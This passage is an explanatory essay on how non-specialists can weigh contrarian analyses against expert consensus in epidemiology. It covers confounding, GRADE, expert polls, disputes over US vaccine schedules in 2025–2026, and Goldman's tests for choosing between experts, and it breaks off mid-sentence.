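# Expert Consensus and Outside Critics in Epidemiology: How to Weigh a Contrarian Analysis

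## Experts, outsiders and epidemiological evidence

Epidemiology is the study of how often diseases occur in different groups of people, and why. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer, and governments relied on their advice when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Most of their evidence comes from observing people's ordinary lives rather than from controlled experiments, so almost every finding leaves some room to argue for other explanations. Much of the data is public and anyone with statistical training can use the methods, so people from other fields publish their own analyses of epidemiological questions. Some of these contradict what most epidemiologists believe. Economists, psychologists and other social scientists face the same kind of challenge.

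Such an analysis looks competent, with data, charts and references, and it concludes that most specialists are wrong. A reader can follow parts of it but cannot fully check either the analysis or the specialists' case, which may be scattered over hundreds of papers.

Grundmann, in *Experts*, describes a German case from 2019. The country's society of lung specialists had reviewed some 400 papers and concluded that nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines emit, harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist with the title of professor, published a reply that 113 others signed, most of them doctors. He argued that the epidemiologists had mistaken correlation for causation. Smokers inhale the gases at a million times the concentration, he said, and would die within months if the official view were right. On a television talk show, Köhler was quick and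 appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist facing him argued awkwardly and cited study after study, and the audience was left confused. Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the area agreed with his opponent. Viewers could not have worked this out from the debate, though they could have found it on Wikipedia in a few minutes.

One popular answer to this predicament is the slogan "do your own research". Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, describe it as a call for people to set aside an answer they know experts have given and reach their own. They suggest it may have originated with Milton William "Bill" Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist of the 1990s and the earliest source they know of, who told audiences to "believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". The slogan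 spread mostly through social media. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., used it in advising parents about vaccines, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Kennedy advises parents to ‘do your own research’ on vaccines*.

Following the slogan "do your own research" is harder than it seems, because a person has to gather a fair sample of the evidence and then judge its quality, and both skills usually come from training and feedback. Ballantyne and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteers learned to diagnose patients from imperfect symptoms. They started out cautious, but after a few cases their confidence well exceeded their accuracy. The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and argues that lay research on expert topics is likely to undermine knowledge. Sedona Chinn and Ariel Hasell surveyed about 1,000 Americans in December 2020 and again in March 2021, and those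 who liked the phrase grew more distrustful of science and more misinformed about COVID-19 in between. This is weaker evidence against the slogan than it first appears, because Chinn also told Barncard (2023), in *During pandemic, proponents of ‘doing your own research’ believed more COVID misinformation*, that liking the phrase goes with rather little searching for information. The survey therefore measured an attitude and doesn't show what happens to people who do check the evidence.

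### Who counts as an expert

An expert knows far more truths about a domain than most people do and can use them to answer new questions in it. Goldman (2001) proposed a similar definition in *Experts*. He added a minimum standard, because avoiding a few popular errors does not make someone an expert, even in a field where nearly everyone is ignorant. He also distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one.

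Philosophers have found problems with Goldman's definition of experts, which depends on who has the truth. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get any answer at once from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can give true answers but is still no mathematician, so Grundmann defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it. The two definitions usually pick out the same people. A more practical difficulty with Goldman's definition is that readers cannot see who has the truth while the dispute is going on. They have to rely on outward signs, and Goldman uses such signs in a set of tests for choosing between rival experts.

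An outsider is someone who makes a claim in a field without training or a research record in it, whatever their standing elsewhere. Being an outsider is always relative to a field, and very distinguished people qualify:

- Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was an outsider to epidemiology when he attacked the campaign against smoking in Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*.
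- Andrew Gelman, a professor of statistics and political science at Columbia University, was an outsider to the study of infectious disease when he criticised a coronavirus survey in 2020.
- Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in chemistry, was an outsider when he began forecasting COVID-19 deaths.

Calling a critic an outsider does not settle whether the critic is right. Outsiders also differ in how close they are to the field. A statistician is much closer to epidemiology than a chemist is, since so much of an epidemiologist's work is statistics. But the statistician may not know how doctors record diagnoses, which exposures tend to go together, or what earlier studies have already ruled out. Ballantyne calls passing judgment in a field without such knowledge "epistemic trespassing".

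Epidemiologists can also make judgments outside their expertise. In *What Do Experts Know?* (April 2020), Fileva pointed out that a recommendation to lock down a country includes estimates of economic and psychological costs, and a judgment about how to weigh them against deaths from the virus. Epidemiologists have no special knowledge of most of these matters, so even their unanimous support for a lockdown would not amount to expert knowledge that it was a good idea overall.

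Some critics are dissenting insiders, trained researchers who reject the majority view in their own field. In October 2020, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya argued in the *Great Barrington Declaration* for protecting the vulnerable while immunity built up among everyone else. All three held university posts and listed epidemiology among their fields. *The Politics of Scientific Consensus*, an article in the campaigning left-wing magazine Science for the People, describes their position as a minority opinion among public health researchers, some of whom organised a counter-petition. Bhattacharya has since become director of the US National Institutes of Health (CBS News, *National Institutes of Health Director Dr. Jay Bhattacharya on "Face the Nation"*, 2026). The appointment gave him authority over research funding, but it did not change how many of his colleagues had agreed with him in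 2020.

Expert consensus is what a large majority of the relevant experts believe, and a contrarian claim contradicts it. Whether a claim is contrarian can depend on the date. *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004) recounts that in the early 1950s a substantial number of senior biostatisticians and epidemiologists doubted the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1957, a study group with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute judged the case proved "beyond a reasonable doubt", as quoted in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Fisher's letters to the *British Medical Journal* questioning that evidence date from the summer of 1957.

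### The evidence they argue about

Two study designs come up often. In a cohort study, researchers enrol people who do not yet have a disease, record who has a particular exposure (such as a habit, a pollutant or a medicine), and follow them to see who develops the disease. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the exposure at random.

Suppose a cohort study follows 2,000 people, half of them coffee drinkers, and counts cases of a lung disease. The numbers here are invented.

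| | Coffee drinkers | Fell ill | Non-drinkers | Fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 750 | 75 (10%) | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| Non-smokers | 250 | 5 (2%) | 750 | 15 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |

Start with the bottom row. The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 8% divided by 4%, or 2. Coffee drinkers fell ill twice as often. (A relative risk of 2 could equally describe two cases in a million against one, so it is always worth asking for the plain percentages as well.)

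Researchers usually assess whether chance could explain the difference by calculating a 95% confidence interval. The method produces a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study, if chance were the only source of error. For a relative risk, the interval is usually calculated from the logarithm, which here has a standard error of √(1/80 − 1/1,000 + 1/40 − 1/1,000), or about 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm and converting back gives an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.9. This excludes 1, the relative risk that would mean no difference. With the same percentages but only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 6.4, and we would learn very little from the study.

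Coffee has no effect in this example, although the larger study looks solid. The risk is 10% for smokers and 2% for non-smokers, whether or not they drink coffee. The coffee drinkers fell ill more often because more of them smoked. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The confidence interval did not reveal the confounding because it accounts only for chance.

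Researchers deal with confounding by comparing like with like, as the upper rows of the table do, but they can do this only for factors they have thought of and measured reasonably well. A randomised trial avoids the problem because random assignment spreads smokers, and every other kind of person, about evenly between the groups. But researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to smoke for forty years, and many of the questions that attract contrarians will never have a decisive trial.

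Selection bias is a different fault that comes from how people get into a study. In April 2020 a Stanford University team recruited residents of Santa Clara County, California, through Facebook advertisements to measure how many people in the county had antibodies to the coronavirus, a sign of past infection. Tests were scarce, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2020) at Harvard noted that people who suspected they had been infected were probably more eager to volunteer. If so, the share of people with antibodies would be higher in the sample than in the county.

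A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. This reduces the error due to chance but does not remove any bias that the studies share. Ten copies of the coffee study would give a pooled interval of about 1.8 to 2.2, a narrow range around the wrong answer. Köhler's complaint about the nitrogen oxide research was of this general kind, and shared bias is possible. But "correlation is not causation" can be said of any cohort study. It becomes a serious objection when the critic names the third factor and shows that it is large enough to produce the result.

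### Three things a critic may do

Gelman, Fisher and Levitt were all outsiders who challenged claims about disease, but they were doing different jobs.

Gelman looked for an error in a Stanford study that had found 50 positives among 3,330 volunteers, or 1.5%. After adjusting the sample to resemble the county, the Stanford team announced that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. If that was right, the virus killed a far smaller share of the infected than many people feared. But the estimate was vulnerable to errors in the test. A test that gave a false positive for 1.5% of uninfected people would produce about 50 positives in a sample of that size even if nobody were infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, reanalysed the published figures, allowing for uncertainty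 about the test's accuracy, and found them compatible with the team's estimate and also with almost no infections. This kind of reanalysis requires statistical skill and access to the numbers, but only a modest knowledge of viruses. It can show that the data don't support a claim without showing that the claim is false. In *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, published in *Chance*, Gelman wrote that the Stanford team's beliefs might well be true, but that their data did not show it.

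Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but suggested that a common genetic cause might lie behind both the smoking and the cancer. The gene would then play the role that smoking plays for coffee in the table. The idea was coherent, and no single study of the time could rule it out, but it could not account for the rise in lung cancer. Cases had increased steeply within a few decades, as *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains, and a population's genes do not change that quickly, whereas smoking habits had changed. A rival explanation has to fit everything already known about the disease, including facts well outside the study it disputes. This is where an outsider's limited knowledge of the field does the most damage, and Fisher's brilliance as a statistician did little to make up for it.

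In February 2020 Levitt predicted that China would end up with around 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths, and by 16 March the count stood at 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, as the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported. That July he wrote that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in four weeks" with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The official American toll later passed 1.1 million. In *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (Times Higher Education, 2023), he said he regretted the prediction, though he still thought the official count misleading. Lay readers can check a forecast afterwards without understanding how it was made. But a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's reliability, since someone who had judged Levitt on China alone would have trusted his forecast for the United States.

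Keeping these jobs apart helps because critics often move from one to another in a single article. A critic may find a real mistake in a study, then say what is really causing the disease, and then predict what will happen next year. Being right about the mistake does not automatically make the critic's claims about the cause or the future credible.

### How far an argument should move a reader

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In its most convenient form it uses odds:

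posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. If a contrarian claim starts at 1 to 19 (a 5% chance), and the analysis is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, multiplying the prior odds by four gives posterior odds of 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance.

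People tend to skip the second half of that ratio. An analysis may be what we would expect if the claim were true, but a reader also has to ask how often someone would produce an equally persuasive one for a false claim. When many people are searching through public data, the answer may be "quite often", and then the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. For example, we would see the doubled risk in the bottom row of the table on coffee if coffee caused the disease, but also if coffee drinkers simply smoked more.

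The rule also shows how to respond when a critic finds an error. Once Gelman had shown how little the Santa Clara data could distinguish between a widespread infection and a rare one, their likelihood ratio fell towards 1, and readers should have returned to roughly the odds they held before the study came out rather than swinging to the opposite conclusion. On a technical question, most people have little to base those earlier odds on except what the specialists believe. How strong that evidence is depends on how the specialists came to agree.

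## How an expert consensus is formed, and how it differs from an official position

Public health specialists usually reach a consensus from several studies rather than one decisive study. Some specialists run the studies, others collect the results and judge how far to trust them, and a committee then decides what to advise doctors and parents. For example, countries with the same evidence give different advice on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

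Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver. A mother who carries it can infect her baby at birth. About nine in ten babies infected this way carry the virus for life, with a high risk of cirrhosis or liver cancer. Most adults who catch it recover. Health authorities have to decide which babies should get a dose of vaccine on their first day.

### From trials to a grade

The process starts with a systematic review. Researchers decide in advance which studies will count, which makes it harder to pick the ones that suit a conclusion. They then search for all of those studies, check each for faults and pool the results where they can. In 2006, Lee, Gong and colleagues published a review on hepatitis B for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. They found 29 randomised trials in babies whose mothers carried the virus. Four of these compared the vaccine with a placebo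 or no treatment, and their pooled relative risk of infection was 0.28, with a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.40. If 80 of every 100 babies would otherwise catch the virus, a realistic figure when mothers are most infectious, vaccination reduces the number to about 22, and vaccination with an injection of antibodies reduces it to about 6.

Reviewers then grade the evidence, most often with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group began developing in 2000. They rate their certainty about each outcome separately, so the evidence on a vaccine can have one grade for preventing infection and another for a rare side effect. The grades are high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably quite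 different from the estimate.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers mark it down for any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by losing track of many participants.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
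- **Indirectness:** the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few cases, so the confidence interval is wide.
- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results seem to have stayed in the drawer.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence for three reasons. The first is a large effect. A relative risk above 2 (or below 0.5) can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 (or below 0.2) can raise it two. The second is a risk that rises steadily with the dose, and the third is confounding that would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. The system needs these rules for questions like whether smoking causes lung cancer, because no one has run a trial that made people smoke. Smokers' risk of lung cancer is ten or more times as high as other people's and rises with the number of cigarettes,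 which is enough to lift the evidence from low to high. The invented coffee study had a relative risk of only 2, and smoking accounted for all of it. GRADE therefore discourages reviewers from raising the rating for an effect when they still have serious doubts about the studies behind it.

Reviewers using GRADE must record their reasons, but they can still grade the same evidence differently. In the hepatitis B review, Lee and colleagues considered only five of the 29 trials to be of high quality. One reviewer might therefore lower the grade from high to moderate for risk of bias. For babies whose mothers tested negative for the virus, that reviewer might lower it another level for indirectness, because the trials didn't enrol such babies. Another reviewer might leave both grades unchanged.

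Contrarian articles often quote these grades, which are easy to misread. "Low certainty" means that further research could well change the size of the estimated effect, or even remove it, not that the reviewers think there is no effect. Many things doctors do every day have only low-certainty evidence behind them.

### Where value judgements enter

A committee turns the graded evidence into advice. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, does this for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Under GRADE, a committee considers how serious the disease is, how the benefits compare with the harms, what patients care about, what the treatment costs and whether it is practical. It then makes a strong recommendation, which it thinks nearly everyone should follow, or a conditional one,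 where the right choice depends on the person.

There is little dispute about vaccinating babies against hepatitis B at birth when the mother is infected, but countries differ on whether to vaccinate all other babies at birth. Denmark tests pregnant women and vaccinates at birth only if the mother is infected, and most developed countries do much the same, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Begins Process to Align U.S. Core Childhood Vaccine* (2025). The World Health Organization recommends a dose at birth for every baby, and for years ACIP did too. ACIP reasoned that testing misses some infected mothers and that a baby can also catch the virus from someone else at home.

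Suppose that, because of missed infections in mothers, one baby in 20,000 would catch the virus at birth (an invented figure). That is 50 infections in a million babies. If the vaccine works as well as it did in the trials, vaccinating all million would prevent about 36 of them. An epidemiologist can estimate this number, and can also point out that it would be 360 in a country whose testing missed ten times as many infected mothers. But no trial can settle whether preventing 36 infections is worth a million injections, nearly all of them to babies who were never in danger. Two committees could therefore accept every number here and still give opposite advice.

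Fileva's point that lockdown recommendations contain judgements outside epidemiology therefore also applies to ordinary medical advice. Reviewers also make value judgements before the committee stage, when they choose which outcomes are important enough to grade. So someone who rejects a committee's recommendation may not be contradicting any expert belief about facts, depending on which part of the reasoning they reject.

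### Polls and negotiated statements in social science

Economists and psychologists also write systematic reviews, but few of their fields have a committee with standing like ACIP's, so finding out what they believe as a group usually requires asking them.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school does this for economics. It puts short statements to standing panels of well-known economists, who agree or disagree on a five-point scale and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes every answer under the economist's name. In 2012 it asked its American panel whether limits on rent increases, in cities such as New York and San Francisco, had improved the supply and quality of affordable rental housing. Only 2% agreed and 81% disagreed. In 2015 it asked whether raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among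 low-wage workers. About a quarter agreed, about a quarter disagreed, and most of the rest were uncertain. The panel is therefore much better evidence for a claim about "what economists think" of rent control than for one about the minimum wage. The panels are small, the center picks the members mostly from elite universities, and many of them answer questions outside their own specialty. A lopsided result is still good evidence of what economists think about the statement as it was worded.

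A negotiated statement is more ambitious, because the experts also have to agree on its content. The largest recent attempt concerned smartphones. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, and other researchers fiercely disputed this. For *A Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Impacts of Smartphone and Social Media* (2025), Capraro, Globig and colleagues convened more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines to consider 26 claims. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the claims came from Haidt's book and the researchers represented 20 countries.

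The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The method is meant to let people learn from one another without the loudest or most senior person dominating. The panellists first rated the claims and suggested about 1,400 references. The organisers reviewed this literature and drafted a statement on each claim, and the panellists then rated the drafts.

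Between 92% and 97% of respondents rated the main conclusions as accurate or somewhat accurate. Those conclusions were that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries over the past 20 years, that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause sleep problems, and that use correlates with attention problems and behavioural addiction. Respondents also agreed that social media use among girls may be associated with body dissatisfaction and some other harms, that the evidence on social deprivation was limited, and that the evidence for age limits and school bans was preliminary.

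Of these conclusions, only the one about sleep states that phones cause anything, and it qualifies the claim with "can". A statement that has to satisfy 120 people with opposing views tends to become weaker until nearly all of them can accept it, so we can infer little about support for the strong version from 95% support for the weak one. The panel may have remained as divided as before on Haidt's main claim, that the new technology drove the decline in mental health.

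People who wanted a clear answer read more into the study than it supported. AEI welcomed it as firmer support for regulation than voters' demands, although the panel had called the evidence for age limits preliminary. *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, argued that whether the evidence is strong enough depends on who has to decide and what standard of proof they choose. That is a fair point about policy, since a parent needs less proof than a criminal court, but it shifts the discussion from what the experts believe to what people should do.

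An anonymous commenter on After Babel complained that the article relied on the first survey, which the organisers ran before they had reviewed the literature. According to the commenter, many panellists had reported replicated field studies capable of showing cause and effect, but the organisers could find no such studies for many of the claims. The comment also quoted Capraro as saying that the causal evidence covered only sleep. Such a comment is a poor source, but if the discrepancy is real, many of the experts were answering from a mistaken impression of their own field's evidence, which would be a serious problem for expert polls in general. The organisers have also used a more modest title, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, for a preprint whose abstract reports what "a large majority" accept.

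### Measuring how many experts agree

One way to measure a consensus is to count papers. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified 11,944 abstracts on climate change and reported that 97.1% of those taking a position endorsed human-caused warming. Critics pointed out that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. Cook's defenders replied that researchers don't use abstracts to restate what everybody in the field already accepts, just as few biologists affirm evolution in theirs. The defenders were probably right, and when Cook's team asked authors to classify their own papers, the result was almost the same. But paper counts depend on which papers are included in the denominator, and they give extra weight to people who publish a lot.

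Surveys avoid that problem, but busy scientists delete them. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried to make answering as easy as possible. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists to respond to a single statement about what causes COVID-19, on a five-point scale, in about ten seconds. A coordinator at each institution emailed their own colleagues, so the invitation did not come from a stranger. The survey covered 30 institutions in 12 countries and drew 6,807 responses, according to Lab News' *Durham points the way for rapid delivery global surveys*.

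That is a response rate of 34%, which Vickers's university described as one of the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists. Still, about two-thirds of the scientists did not respond. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of those who responded agreed with a statement, but only 80% of the others would have. The true figure would then be about 85%. This difference would hardly matter for most purposes. It matters more when opinion is closer to evenly divided, or when people with unpopular opinions are less likely to respond.

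The value of a survey also depends on who is asked. Emailing every scientist at a university reaches chemists and geologists along with virologists, and a geologist who agrees that a virus causes COVID-19 is mostly repeating what the virologists said. Vickers and colleagues want to track particular scientific communities as well as scientists at large, which would help if enough specialists answer. Linköping University (2025) reported that their network had grown from 30 institutions to 80, with about 50,000 researchers, but that the organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

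### Pressure to conform, money and politics

A survey can count only the opinions that people are willing to give. In October 2020, days after the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote to a colleague about its "fringe epidemiologists" and called for "a quick and devastating published take down". The email became public only about a year later, so it can't have frightened anyone at the time. But Collins ran the agency that funds much of American medical research, and a young epidemiologist could suspect, without seeing the email, that openly supporting the declaration might harm their career. Such pressure makes agreement look more complete than it is, which is one reason to prefer anonymous surveys, though named answers like the Clark Center's do give panellists a reason to think carefully.

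Money can affect which evidence gets attention. Cristin Kearns and colleagues reported in 2016 that the American sugar industry had paid Harvard researchers for a 1967 review that played down sugar's part in heart disease and blamed fat. The review did not disclose this funding. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer later disputed the idea of a conspiracy, arguing that food companies of all kinds commonly funded such research and that the Harvard group already believed fat was the main culprit. Their account seems plausible, and it is more awkward than bribery, because it means a funder can change the balance of a literature by paying people who already agree with it, even if everyone involved is sincere.

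Politicians have a more direct method, since they can often choose who sits on the committee.

### US vaccine policy in 2025 and 2026

Experts' beliefs are usually close to their committee's recommendations and the government's stated position. The three can differ, as they did early in the pandemic, when the World Health Organization denied that COVID-19 was airborne and many aerosol specialists disagreed. They also differed over vaccines in the United States in 2025.

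In June 2025 Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines before he became health secretary, removed all 17 members of ACIP and appointed replacements. He said this was necessary to restore public trust, and cited a 2009 report as showing that 97% of members had financial conflicts of interest. Meller (2026), in *The Truth About Vaccine Schedules*, a fiercely critical essay by a physician, replies that the 97% referred to errors in paperwork. Meller also cites a study in *JAMA* that found conflicts on the committee fell from 42.8% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. Conflicts of interest are a good reason to be wary of a committee, but on these figures there was less reason in 2025 than in previous decades. Replacing the 17 members also could not change what thousands of other vaccine researchers thought.

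The new committee voted in December 2025 to stop recommending a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. Officials noted that most developed countries don't give the dose to everyone. This argument seems respectable given the invented numbers above, but it depends on American testing being as thorough as testing in those countries, and some American women get little or no medical care before they give birth.

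The CDC had much weaker grounds for changing its web page on autism. Until November 2025 the page said that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency then rewrote it to call this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to autism. Kennedy told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. Officials argued that research had concentrated on a few vaccines and ingredients. But no study can rule out every possible effect, however small, and by that standard nobody could say that anything is harmless. Large studies had repeatedly found no link, and medical societies continued to say so. Most experts had not changed their minds, so the page no longer reflected expert opinion.

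In January 2026 the CDC reduced its vaccine recommendations for all children to cover 11 diseases. The administration relied on a scientific assessment by the health department that compared American recommendations with those of other rich countries. According to the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the assessment found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of its peers, and more than twice as many doses as some European nations. Officials also wanted to give parents more choice and worried about falling public trust.

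The comparison shows that competent committees elsewhere manage with shorter lists, but it contains no evidence that the extra vaccines are unsafe or don't work. Geigner (2026), in *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark's Vaccination Schedules*, is openly hostile to the administration but reports a good objection from a Danish official, that Denmark has free health care for all, fewer serious cases of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against, and a population that trusts its government. A schedule that suits Denmark may not suit a country without these things. Geigner also complains that the change bypassed the usual process, with no sign that even Kennedy's own committee had asked for it.

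HealthDay's *Trump Signs Order Calling for Fewer Childhood Vaccines* lists the vaccines that the assessment would keep only for children at high risk, including those against hepatitis A and B, meningococcal disease and the respiratory virus RSV. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for pediatricians, published a rival schedule that still covers 18 diseases. This schedule is also an official position, written by a committee without polling the academy's members on each vaccine. It is probably a better guide to what specialists believe than the CDC's January list, because the committee worked from the published evidence and nobody had replaced its members to get a different answer.

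The academy and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge, blocked the January schedule, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration appealed only against the ruling on the 13 appointees. Its lawyer told the appeals court on 6 October that the ruling had left the committee unable to meet, since a court might also block any new members. The medical groups' lawyer called the block "important protection for America's public health". Some of the appeal judges were uneasy about the block, and the chief judge said Murphy had not explained what made it lawful. These arguments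 concern procedure and a judge's powers, so a court's decision about which schedule is in force is not evidence about whether that schedule is medically sound.

President Trump returned to the subject with two executive orders. In May, he told the CDC and ACIP to review the January assessment and update the schedule. On 10 August, he set out the administration's own list of 11 diseases and, according to Patient Care Online (2026), called for plans on separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines and on alternatives to the aluminium in some vaccines. The White House presented the August order as a matter of parental choice and of matching other countries, though Trump cited autism at the signing, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*. The advocacy group Vaccinate Your Family (2026) objected that the order had no scientific rationale.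 The order had no direct legal effect on the schedule, which only the CDC's director can change, after an open meeting of ACIP, as the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) noted.

| Schedule | Diseases covered for all children | Standing after the March ruling |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, before January 2026 | 18 | In force again |
| CDC, January 2026 | 11 | Blocked |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 18 | A professional body's advice |
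| Presidential order, August 2026 | 11 | Does not change the CDC schedule |

(News reports sometimes give the older CDC figure as 17, because people count the diseases differently.)

By the October hearing, ACIP had not met since the March ruling. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that new federal advice had stalled even as regulators approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. Officials could still change guidance without the committee. On 23 September the health department reworded its advice to doctors on COVID-19 vaccines, according to *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A group of states has challenged the January schedule in a California court. The judge let the case proceed, and the administration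 has again asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul*.

By 11 August, 30 states had announced that they would no longer rely solely on the CDC's vaccine recommendations and would turn instead to groups such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, according to CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*. Families in neighboring states may therefore get different official advice about the same vaccine, even though the evidence is the same.

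## How a non-specialist can judge experts, and what their agreement adds

A parent who hears the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagree about a vaccine cannot settle the question by learning immunology over a weekend, so the parent has to decide which of them to trust. Goldman describes this as the problem of a novice facing two experts. The novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth relying on, and two people who both seem to be experts give opposite answers. Scientists who judge one another have an easier time, because they can compare a colleague's claims with what they already know. The novice needs evidence about the experts themselves, and Goldman lists five sources of it:

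- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the degrees they award
- interests and biases that might distort an expert's judgement
- track records of past success

He gives no formula for combining the five, and some are much easier to use than others.

### Judging by arguments

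Goldman calls a novice's justification for accepting an expert's conclusion direct when the novice has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Gelman's criticism of the Santa Clara survey comes close to giving readers this kind of justification, since anyone can redo the arithmetic on false positives. But judging whether the test could be wrong often enough to matter requires laboratory records, and most readers have to take somebody's word for what those records show. Goldman calls claims like this one about the test's error rate esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so direct justification is rare.

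Indirect justification comes from the way the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, a novice who can't assess the answers may still infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman says this is different from debating skill, but he admits the two are hard to tell apart. Köhler's television debate, in which the better speaker had the weaker case, shows the danger of confusing them. Written exchanges are safer because everyone has time to reply, and a patient reader can list the objections and check which ones got an answer.

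The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), is more hopeful about this kind of test. One of her warning signs is an expert who keeps repeating a claim after others have rebutted it. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossil whales, starting with a four-legged ancestor, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the evidence. But if the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reader would again be unable to judge, because checking that reply requires knowledge of fossils. The test therefore identifies careless contrarians much more reliably than well-prepared ones.

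### Credentials, interests and track records

Credentials are the easiest evidence to find. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement among experts, because examiners award a doctorate when they are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts the examiners accept. A degree is therefore good evidence that someone knows what is settled in a field, but it is much less useful for choosing between two people who both have one.

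Goldman cites a 1999 study in *JAMA* as evidence that experts' interests can affect their conclusions. Published analyses of new cancer drugs reached an unfavourable conclusion 38% of the time when a non-profit organisation had paid for them, and 5% of the time when a drug company had. This doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted their results, since a company may mostly pay for studies of drugs it already expects to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because everyone a novice might consult has it. For example, researchers in a field that competes with others for grants all have a reason to make their findings sound more certain than they are.

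Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Novices can eventually check many statements that they can't assess now. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who gets a series of such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Goldman adds that we can then reasonably trust the people this astronomer trains.

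Only a few predictions in epidemiology can be checked as clearly as the prediction of an eclipse. If cigarettes cause lung cancer, the disease should become rarer some decades after people quit smoking. American men began quitting in large numbers in the 1960s, and their death rate from lung cancer peaked around 1990 and has since fallen by more than half.

### What a second expert's agreement adds

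When two experts disagree, most people would want to know what the other experts think. Epistemic modesty, the view that one's belief should follow the balance of opinion among peers and experts, depends on those opinions being informative. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that counting how many experts hold each view can mislead.

Call the claim H, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. The likelihood ratio of X's opinion is

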